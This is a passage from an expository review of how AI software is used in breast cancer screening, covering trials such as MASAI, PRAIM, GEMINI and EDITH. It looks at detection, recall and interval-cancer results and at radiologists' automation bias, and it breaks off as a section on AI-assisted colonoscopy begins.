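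The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* allows a comparison between using AI in place of a radiologist and adding it to two radiologists. Lehnen and colleagues enrolled 15,356 women, and an examination went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist or the AI flagged it. The middle row of the table is a calculated average over the study's ten readers.

| Who reads | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
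|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 1,848 | 704 | about 110 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

Adding the AI to two radiologists raised cancer detection from 0.68% to 0.75% of women. It also led to 61% more consensus reviews and 22% more recalls, or 86 more reviews and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer found. One radiologist and the AI would have found about five more cancers than two radiologists, with only 15 more recalls, but so small a difference in cancers could easily be due to chance.

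The AI missed 13 cancers, and the radiologists found all of them. Eight scored 9, just below the cut-off of 10. One examination scored 10, but because of a spot in the other breast. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of those scored 2, 6 and 7. A programme that had dropped a radiologist would have risked missing some of these cancers.

Of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged, one was confined to the milk ducts and nine were invasive. All nine invasive cancers were "luminal-A-like", meaning luminal cancers whose cells divide slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. It also fits poorly with the Korean study, in which AI missed luminal cancers more often than other types. The two studies used different software, and ten cancers are too few to establish which types AI finds that readers miss.

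The study counted only cancers found at that screening round, so it cannot show how many cancers all three readers missed. The radiologists saw the AI's result at every consensus meeting, including those that a radiologist's flag had triggered. Seeing it may have helped them confirm some of the 105 cancers credited to double reading. It may also have led them to dismiss a cancer that only a radiologist had flagged, in which case the third-reader arrangement would be less safe for such cancers than it looks.

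### An alert after the radiologists have decided

A programme can avoid that problem by showing the AI's result only for examinations that the radiologists have already cleared. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the Scottish GEMINI study, tested this approach with 10,889 women. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared. Senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, which raised detection from 9.7 to 10.7 per 1,000 women.

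The panel thus reviewed about 122 examinations for each cancer, though 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. For just over half of the flags they dismissed, the readers could see that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. The software did not use earlier images. Another 37% of the dismissed flags were on benign features or calcified blood vessels.

Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so one radiologist had suspected cancer and a colleague had overruled them. For those women, the AI alert reopened a disagreement between radiologists. Dividing cancers into "only the radiologist" and "only the AI" leaves out this benefit.

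The GEMINI study also simulated a way to offset the work of the extra reviews. A second radiologist would read an examination only if the first reader or the AI recommended recall. This would have removed 37% of human readings without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine screening found. Combined with the alert, the reduction would be 31% if one senior reader reviewed each flag, and 19% if three did.

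On paper this combination protects both kinds of cancer well. It could miss a cancer that only the second radiologist would find if the AI had also cleared the examination, but there were no such cancers in this small group of women. However, nobody has read under these conditions. A first reader who knows that often no colleague will look afterwards may read more carefully, or may rely on the AI as a second reader. The software also could not process about one examination in ten, and those women would still need two readers.

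### Leaving low-scoring examinations to one reader or none

Triage saves work by relying most on the AI for the scans it scores as least suspicious. In the Capital Region of Denmark, a commercial system has assigned mammograms to one or two readers since November 2021, and it marks lesions in the higher-risk women, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. A single reader can still catch a cancer that the AI scores low, but if no one reads the scan, the cancer can't be found until the next screen or the first symptoms.

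The number of cancers missed this way depends on the cut-off. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated several cut-offs on 122,969 Norwegian examinations that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. If radiologists had skipped examinations with scores of 1 to 5, they would have had half as much to read, and screening would have found cancer in 0.60% of women instead of 0.61%. If they had read only examinations with a score of 10, screening would have found cancer in 0.53% of women, a loss of about one screen-detected cancer in eight.

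The German list of AI misses includes examples of such a loss. If radiologists there had not read the exams with scores of 1 to 5, they would have missed two of the 115 cancers, both with a score of 2. One was an early cancer in the milk ducts. The other, which one of the two radiologists had caught, was a triple-negative tumour with rapidly dividing cells in a 65-year-old woman.

In a newer Norwegian simulation using 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, human reading fell by about 70% and 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers were missed, according to Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

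In a French study of 55,589 examinations that a first reader had cleared, AI rated 76.6% as low risk. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports 183 additional recalls and 12 cancers, one of them in the low-risk group. The article credits the recalls to the AI, but they more likely came from the second human readers, since an AI is unlikely to recall a woman it has just rated as low risk. If so, the second readers found one cancer in more than 42,000 low-risk examinations.

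Triage alone does not help detect the cancers that only the AI would find. It sends high-scoring examinations to two radiologists, who would have read them anyway in a double-reading programme. Any gain has to come from the AI's marks, from sending high scores straight to consensus, or from readers missing fewer cancers when cancer is more common among the examinations they read. The Norwegian researchers put the possible gain of the first scheme at 0.63% of women with a cancer found, if the readers at consensus recognised every interval cancer that the scheme sent them. The British arbitration results suggest that they would miss most of these cancers.

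### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues (2025) proposed a different division of work, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). When the AI is certain, it decides alone, even if the decision is to recall the patient, and two radiologists read every other examination. The team tested the idea on 41,469 examinations from the Dutch programme, using half to choose the thresholds and the other half to measure the results.

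The software in *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* first looks for suspicious regions and estimates the probability that each is malignant. It then combines these probabilities into a score for the examination from 1 to 100. The researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty. Some came directly from the probability and others from Monte Carlo dropout, in which the network analyses the same region many times with random parts of the network switched off. Widely varying results indicate high uncertainty.

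The best measure was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. For a mean probability $p$, the usual formula is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 when $p$ is one half and falls towards 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If entropy exceeds a threshold, two radiologists read the examination regardless of its score. Otherwise, the score alone determines whether to recall the woman.

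The AI decided 38.1% of the examinations in the test half. The scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading. The AI alone, at a threshold that gave similar detection, would have recalled 52.8 per 1,000, so handing the uncertain cases to human readers more than halved the recall rate.

Most of the cancers that only a radiologist would find were sent to a radiologist. For example, a 63-year-old woman's cancer scored 44, too low for recall, but went to double reading because its uncertainty was 0.98. Only one screen-detected cancer was missed, a cluster of calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. It had a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. The two original radiologists had disagreed about it.

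The scheme's weak point is a tumour to which the network gives a very low probability. Entropy measures only how far the averaged probability lies from one half, so such a tumour counts as a certain negative. The triple-negative cancer that scored 2 in Germany might have been such a case, though different software scored it.

The scheme has an advantage over arbitration panels for cancers that only the AI would find, because nobody can overrule the AI when its confidence is high. But if its confidence is low, the case goes to two radiologists who would miss the cancer.

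A simpler scheme, which ignored uncertainty and sent only the examinations with the highest scores to double reading, had to send 91.1% of all examinations to keep detection and recall at the same level. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of using uncertainty, because the simpler scheme could only clear women. The hybrid could also recall them, and the cancers it found that way could make up for others it missed.

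About 19% of the recalls would have happened without any radiologist seeing the images. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could check the AI's recalls. The radiologists could then also dismiss correct recalls.

### Heat maps and warnings of uncertainty

A programme that shows readers the AI's output while they read can still change what the display contains. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with secretly shifted AI categories, also tested heat maps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software. Six radiologists read the 200 mammograms first without AI, then with the categories, and finally with both categories and heat maps.

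AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the results of a study in which the AI suggested a wrong category in some readings. In half of these, the radiologist saw the suggestion before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist decided first, and the researchers counted how often the radiologist then switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

| When the wrong suggestion appeared | Misled without heat maps | Misled with heat maps |
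|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist decided | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heat maps roughly halved the number of wrong suggestions that radiologists followed. When the suggestion came first, the two least experienced radiologists improved most, from an error rate of 41.7% to 20.0%. The two most experienced improved from 30.0% to about 17%.

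There are two reasons to doubt that heat maps would work this well in a clinic. The heat maps always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice and may have become warier of the AI. The researchers also created the errors artificially by altering the category, and if the heat map still came from the software's original analysis, it could contradict the false category and reveal the error. When real software is wrong, its heat map comes from the same faulty analysis. In the knee MRI study by Cabitza and colleagues, radiologists were less accurate with heat maps than without them. The size of the effect within the experiment is also unclear. The odds of following a wrong suggestion given first fell by 62% based on the raw counts, but by 44% in the researchers' adjusted model.

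Pesapane and colleagues recommend an unaided first reading, yet the table shows that forming an opinion first barely protected their radiologists (33.9% against 36.1%). Showing the AI's opinion after every reading can lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they had found as well as to recognize one they had missed. An alert that appears only after a negative decision cannot reverse a decision to recall.

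*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display, presented at the 2026 RSNA radiology conference, that shows readers when to trust the AI. It sorts examinations into three zones: one where the AI's positive result is reliable, one where its negative result is reliable, and an uncertain zone where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this display, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

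The researchers apparently tested the display with readers and not just on stored images. They compared it with unassisted reading, and Manisha Bahl, a team member, called for larger reader studies. Hall does not say how many readers or examinations were involved. The test set must have been heavily enriched with cancers, since about a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, compared with fewer than 3 in 1,000 in the Dutch programme.

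Sensitivity rose by 33 percentage points without a significant change in AUC, which is odd for such a large gain. The display may have made readers more willing to recall women without making them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and a small study could easily have missed the resulting drop in specificity. The result is promising but preliminary.

### Choosing the threshold for the arrangement

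The best threshold for the AI depends on how the reading is arranged, because the arrangement changes what happens when the AI misses a cancer. If the AI is a third reader or an alert, a cancer below the threshold is no more likely to be missed than it would be without AI. But if the AI's marks are on the screen during reading, the reader is more likely to miss a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

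The break-even rule, with its gain $g$ on marked cancers and loss $l$ on unmarked ones, puts a number on this. If a lower threshold reduces the AI's miss rate from $q_1$ to $q_2$, the reader's overall sensitivity rises by

$$(q_1-q_2)(g+l).$$

With the earlier example's values of 8.2 and 13.6 points, cutting the miss rate from 20% to 10% would raise sensitivity by 2.2 points, or 1.5 of the 70 cancers. Taib and colleagues call for calibrating thresholds for assisted reading for this reason. But the formula assumes that $g$ stays the same. A lower threshold also marks more harmless tissue, and readers who see many false marks may accept fewer correct ones, as happened with the older software. Examinations with more marks also took longer to read in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

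Lowering the alert threshold soon yields few additional cancers. At a stricter setting, the GEMINI system would have flagged 896 cleared examinations instead of 1,345 and still found 10 of the 11 extra cancers. The other 449 reviews therefore yielded one cancer, compared with about one per 90 reviews among the first 896.

Lehnen and colleagues considered lowering their cut-off to include masses with a score of 9, while dropping low-scoring calcifications. The AI would have flagged 107 cancers instead of 102, and 1,759 examinations instead of 1,223. But the radiologists had already found the five additional cancers, so the change would have added no detections with the AI as a third reader. It makes more sense where the AI replaces a radiologist.

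The same software can be used with several thresholds. Taib and colleagues displayed every region that Lunit's software scored at 10 or more. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used the same software but counted an examination as flagged only if it scored 40 or more, the threshold at which the software's specificity had matched the average radiologist's. A programme could use a low threshold for marking findings for the reader and a higher one for sending them to consensus.

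Whatever the programme chooses, it has to check the threshold on its own images. *MammoSeek* (2026) gives an extreme example. A public classifier from New York University kept its AUC on images from elsewhere, but it recalled only 24% of the suspicious breasts at the threshold that had given 90% specificity on the development data. A threshold's effect can also change over time at a single site. The GEMINI system flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% of older ones from the same centre, possibly because of a change in the X-ray machines' software.

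### Training and accountability

Experiments offer much less guidance on preparing readers than on changing the display, and those on preparing readers have mostly tested short instruction. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* showed some participants a video about AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both before they read 15 mammograms. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared two introductory tutorials for software that assesses lung nodules. Neither study tested months of practice in which readers learn which marks they were wrong to dismiss.

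According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second readers in the Strasbourg experiment practised for half an hour and studied a one-page summary of the AI's common errors. They still dismissed 13 correct marks. Every second reader had the same preparation, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have dismissed more without it.

Thomas Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that readers who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did not vary accountability. Accountability could also lead radiologists to dismiss the AI's correct findings, if having to answer for every false alarm makes them slower to accept a mark that nobody else has seen.

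## What screening trials and programmes have found

In test sets with many AI errors, readers missed between a quarter and a half of the cancers that they could have found alone but the software left unmarked. Researchers have to follow women whose care depends on the reading to learn whether such misses cancel the gains in practice. An earlier technology did well in early studies but then disappointed in the clinic.

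### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998, and clinics widely adopted it. According to *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, early studies suggested that it could help readers miss fewer cancers by finding calcifications and masses. But Fenton and colleagues (2007) found no benefit in American practice, and Lehman and colleagues (2015) found none for digital mammography. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* puts the cost of the software at over $400 million a year, and reports that in some studies it made some radiologists perform worse and recall more women.

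Those hand-designed programs marked a lot of harmless tissue, whereas current software that learns from images can be far more selective. In the German PRAIM study, for example, the alert was set to trigger on about 1.5% of examinations. The older results are therefore a poor guide to how current AI will perform, but they do show that a tool can find cancers in tests and still not help the radiologists who use it every day.

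### MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial

MASAI provides the strongest evidence on current AI because it was a randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software both triaged the mammograms and marked suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The detection rates in the table come from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

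| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found an increase in detection of about 20%. The increases in detection and sensitivity were both statistically significant.

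Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result just met that standard.

Interval cancers matter more than the detection rate for judging harm. Suppose AI support leads readers to find 20 extra cancers per 10,000 women and miss 6 they would otherwise have found. Detection rises by 14 per 10,000, the same increase as in MASAI, but the 6 missed cancers cannot be seen in that figure. Some of these will later appear as interval cancers, which Gommers notes tend to have a worse prognosis than screen-detected ones.

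Even the interval cancer rate shows only a net effect, because AI-supported screening could have prevented some interval cancers and caused others. The test-set experiments suggested that, per 10,000 women, a single reader with AI support might miss 1.6 to 3.1 more of the cancers that the AI also misses. MASAI's confidence interval extends to a net increase of about 3.2 interval cancers per 10,000, so the trial cannot rule out that many extra misses. But its results make it unlikely that the extra misses greatly outnumbered the interval cancers that AI prevented.

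### Why detection rose more than interval cancers fell

With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates correspond to roughly 339 cancers detected at screening with AI and 265 without it, and to about 82 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screens) with AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening detected about 74 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

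Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Many would presumably have been found at the next screen, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others may be overdiagnosed. Gommers gives a general estimate that up to 10% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed, though such estimates vary widely. AI may also have prevented more than 11 interval cancers while readers missed some that double reading would have caught. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since the confidence interval allows for a true reduction of about 33 interval cancers.

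The same arithmetic affects the rise in sensitivity, because interval cancers count as misses. If the AI group had detected 339 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.5%. About two thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from detecting more cancers, and would have appeared even if AI-supported screening had prevented no interval cancers.

If the next screen found fewer cancers in the AI group, that would suggest AI mostly brought diagnoses forward. If it found as many in both groups, overdiagnosis would become a more serious concern.

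Because the trial was randomised, the AI-supported procedure probably caused the difference in detection, but the trial cannot separate the effect of triage from that of the AI marks. About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Some cancers could have been missed without a second reader, while marks on the high-scoring examinations could have helped radiologists find others. A trial that added AI marks without changing the number of readers might give a different result.

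### How often the German alert led to a cancer

PRAIM offers a closer look at readers' decisions, because the software recorded how they responded to its alerts. Eisemann and colleagues report what happened among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software scored the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
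| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after the consensus conference | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

There was one cancer for every 11 alerts. Among the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, about twice the usual share in the study. Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

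Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong. Each examination had two readers, and the alert went to one reader at a time, so the second radiologist might have flagged some of the cancers anyway. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of additional cancers detected because of the alert.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half. The researchers do not yet know how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether the radiologists were right, and the team has named these women as a group to examine.

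### What happened to examinations tagged normal

Radiologists using the software could see its "normal" tags before reading the examinations. If AI reassures readers in ordinary screening as it did in the laboratory, they would probably find fewer of the cancers in examinations tagged "normal".

A comparison is possible because the software also scored examinations in the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

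| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsied | 82 (0.05%) | 86 (0.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,700) | 25 (1 in 4,300) |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal. It found 20, which is 45% fewer. In their experiment, Taib and colleagues found the same proportional loss for cancers that the AI missed.

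The match may be a coincidence. With only 45 cancers, the difference is near the limit of what chance could produce. Radiologists in the AI group also sent just as many normal-tagged examinations to consensus and recalled slightly more of the women, which would be unexpected if the tag had made them less watchful.

The difference could also have come from how examinations ended up in each group. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some preferred other software for suspicious cases because it had better tools. If a radiologist opened an examination tagged as normal, saw something suspicious and switched to the other viewer to report it, the cancer could have been counted in the control group.

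Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the loss would be small, at 16 cancers among 260,739 women, or 0.6 per 10,000. The alert added as many as 7.8 per 10,000. The effect on readers could be as strong in practice as in the laboratory and still do much less harm, because the software confidently clears very few of the cancers that readers can see.

This calculation leaves out normal-tagged cancers that no reader found in either group. Those can be revealed only by interval cancers and later screens, and the results published in 2025 include neither. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. The shorter time may reflect less careful reading or easier images.

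### How far to trust PRAIM's overall result

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates did not differ significantly, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists read their normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group than there should have been. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this imbalance by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. Without the correction, the AI group detected only 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 in the control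 group, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000, compared with 38.4.

The researchers tested the method on a placebo comparison with no real AI effect, and it produced a difference of only 0.8%, close to the expected zero. Several other ways of adjusting gave similar results. These checks are reassuring, but no adjustment can remove bias caused by something a radiologist noticed in the image that the data do not record. The 204 cancers found after alerts are more direct evidence of a benefit than the comparison between groups.

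DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the 1 extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a change that could be due to chance, and detection of the most aggressive grade fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Finding more DCIS could prevent later invasive cancers or add to overdiagnosis, and the PRAIM results do not yet show which.

### Studies that kept AI out of the first reading

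The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm protected readers from automation bias by hiding the AI's answer until they had decided. Two radiologists and the software each assessed the same 55,581 women, and the researchers worked out what different combinations would have found. AuntMinnie gives the numbers of cancers and the change in recalls for AI alone. Eisemann and colleagues cite the change in recalls for one radiologist plus AI. The last recall figure is calculated from a later analysis of the trial's consensus discussions.

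| Who could flag an examination | Cancers found | Recalls compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 4% fewer |
| AI alone | 246 | 47% fewer |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | about 7% more |

One radiologist and the AI together missed 8 of the 269 cancers, while two radiologists missed 19. Every woman had all three assessments, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the results. This paired design therefore needs far fewer women than a randomised trial to detect the same difference.

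The label "AI alone" is misleading because a panel of radiologists discussed every case the software flagged. The software flagged 5.5% of the women, and the panel dismissed about three quarters of those flags. The low recall rate depended on this consensus discussion. Without it, the AI would have recalled more women than the two radiologists did.

The total of 269 also excludes cancers that the radiologists and the AI all missed, and cancers that the panel dismissed. The study cannot show how one radiologist would read without the other, because both were present throughout.

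GEMINI, in Scotland, combined a live alert for 10,889 women with a simulation of replacing some second readings. The two parts deserve different degrees of trust. The table shows the changes from routine double reading reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, assuming one senior reader per review.

| Use of AI | Evidence | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
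|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after double reading | Live | +11 (10.4%) | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replacing some second readings | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together | Partly simulated | +11 (10.4%) | −0.8% | −31% |

The 11 extra cancers are hard to dispute because routine reading finished before the AI's result appeared. The routine readers may even have been more careful than usual, since they knew about the study and detected 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre. Delays to screening during the pandemic could also explain that rise.

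The stable recall rate and the reduced workload depend on the simulation, which assumed that first readers would read exactly as before.

Including the 1,260 women whose images the software could not process also lowers the gain from the extra check, from 1.0 to 0.9 cancers per 1,000 women. An IT error kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI, but their cancer detection and recall rates were similar to those of the other women. The researchers do not yet have interval cancer results.

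### Single reading in Korea and routine use in Denmark

Most of these results come from programmes with two readers, but South Korea uses one. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI support there. Breast radiologists read the mammograms of 24,543 women first without AI and then with it, according to *The AI-STREAM Study*, a post about the research.

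CancerNetwork's *AI-Assisted Mammography Screenings Show Preliminary Detection Improvement* reports that screening with AI detected 140 cancers. The detection rate rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, or about 17 more cancers in total, without a significant change in recalls.

Each radiologist was compared with themselves, so differences in skill between readers don't affect the result. But the radiologists also saw the images twice, and might have found some of the 17 cancers on the second look without AI. Radiologists who knew AI would follow may also have read less carefully the first time, which would make the AI's contribution look larger.

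The study could measure only some of the harm AI might cause, because the radiologist searched the images and reached a decision before seeing the AI's answer. The radiologist might then withdraw a correct recall because the AI had not marked the lesion, but the missing mark could not have made the initial search less thorough. The result therefore supports using AI as a second look for a single reader, and is weaker evidence about showing marks from the start.

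*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after the Danish programme introduced AI into routine screening, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Radiologists had a third less reading to do. These figures compare women screened before and after the change, so new equipment, different readers or a change in the women attending could have contributed to the differences. The fall in false positives is still notable because the other studies mostly found little change in recalls or an increase.

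*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a 13% rise in detection, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The review advises against using this figure because the three trials tested different uses of AI. AI replaced a reader in one, triaged examinations in another and gave a single reader a second look in the third, so the average does not describe any arrangement that a programme could adopt.

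None of the three tested the American combination of single reading, yearly screening and tomosynthesis. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, cite those differences as a reason to evaluate AI separately in the United States.

### Why test sets and screening programmes give different answers

Enriched reader studies deliberately include many cancers that the AI misses. These made up 12% of the cancers in Gommers's experiment on the timing of marks and 35% in the one by Taib and colleagues. In PRAIM's control group, only 25 of the 1,202 screen-detected cancers (2.1%) were in examinations that the software had tagged normal.

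These percentages are not fully comparable. The normal tag went only to examinations that the software rated very unlikely to contain cancer, whereas a cancer in a test set counts as missed even if it scores just below the threshold for a mark. PRAIM's 2.1% also excludes cancers that no reader found. But it is the more relevant figure for cancers that readers could miss by trusting a normal tag, and it is below the lowest break-even rate in Gommers's experiment, which was 7% for full concurrent support.

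Test sets can also understate the gains from AI support. It raised sensitivity by three percentage points in the typical reader study that *ESR Essentials* quotes, and by nearly seven in MASAI. The two figures measure different things, since MASAI's includes the effect of triage and counts interval cancers as misses. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, so part of the difference may be that there are more missed cancers for AI to catch in the clinic.

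Readers also saw the AI's output at different stages in the laboratory and in screening, which limits how much reassurance the good screening results offer. The laboratory losses occurred when readers saw the AI's answer during their main reading of the images. In MASAI, PRAIM, ScreenTrustCAD, GEMINI and AI-STREAM, radiologists saw no marks until they had taken a first look or made a first decision.

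The trials therefore show that AI can improve screening when programmes limit what readers see before they have formed an opinion. They provide little evidence that full concurrent support, with marks on the screen from the start, is equally safe. Radiologists in MASAI did know the AI's risk group, and those in PRAIM could see the normal tag, so readers in both studies had some early reassurance. Of the screening studies, these two come closest to testing the laboratory finding.

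### EDITH, the British trial now recruiting

A much larger trial in England may settle some of these questions. EDITH, short for Early Detection using Information Technology in Health, plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in a public trial registry, describes three groups:

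- In the control group, two human readers assess each examination as they do now.
- In the first AI group, one human reader assesses the examination, and the AI then takes the place of the second reader.
- In the second AI group, the AI sorts examinations before anyone reads them. One person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood, and they can see the AI's decision. Examinations with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration.

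The trial randomises whole clinic days, so all women attending a centre on the same day have the same kind of reading. Every centre uses all three kinds of reading and is randomly assigned one AI product. Women whose images the AI cannot process have ordinary double reading but still count in their assigned group, so the results will include these failures, which GEMINI's main figures left out.

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also count interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screen, which should help show whether AI leads to earlier diagnosis, increases overdiagnosis or causes new misses.

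EDITH should measure interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did. If they occur at the rate in the British AIMS data, about 2.9 per 1,000 women, each group of 220,000 would have around 640. A 12% reduction, which was not statistically significant in MASAI, would then be just large enough to reach significance, provided that randomising by clinic day reduces precision only slightly.

The design could also provide evidence about automation bias, because readers in the second AI group know the AI result before they read, while the human reader in the first AI group does not. If readers are less careful when the AI reports a low likelihood, interval cancers should be more common after low-likelihood examinations in the second group than after similar examinations in the other groups. The differing number of readers would confound this comparison, and the registered plan compares each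 AI group only with the control group. The researchers do plan to study how reader behaviour varies with the AI product, its threshold, the reader's experience and the time spent on the task.

Recruitment has only just begun. The registry listed May 2026 as the planned date for the first women to join. On 23 November, the University of Cambridge announced that Cambridgeshire was the first area to start (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua news agency). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment was under way. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

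According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the trial is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. If recruitment lasts until late 2029, the full three-year count of interval cancers cannot be ready before late 2032. The AI products may have changed considerably by then. In PRAIM, the vendor updated the AI models three times in 20 months.

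## Colonoscopy: detection during the procedure and skill without AI

In a colonoscopy, the person searching for disease also controls what the camera shows, whereas a radiologist and an AI reading a mammogram search the same finished image. The endoscopist guides a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the tube. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, an observational study of doctors at work, describes the tube's channels for light, air, water and instruments. Air smooths out the lining, and water washes away residue that blocks the view. The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, which the endoscopist can usually remove during the procedure.

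### Polyps out of view and polyps overlooked

An endoscopist can miss an adenoma because the camera never showed it or because nobody noticed it on the screen. If $e$ is the probability that the camera brings an adenoma into view, and $r$ is the probability that the endoscopist recognises it once it is there, the share missed is

$$m = (1-e) + e(1-r).$$

The first term covers exposure misses, such as an adenoma behind a fold or under residue. The second covers recognition misses, which happen easily because a polyp may be recognisable in only a few frames of a video that runs at 25 to 30 frames a second.

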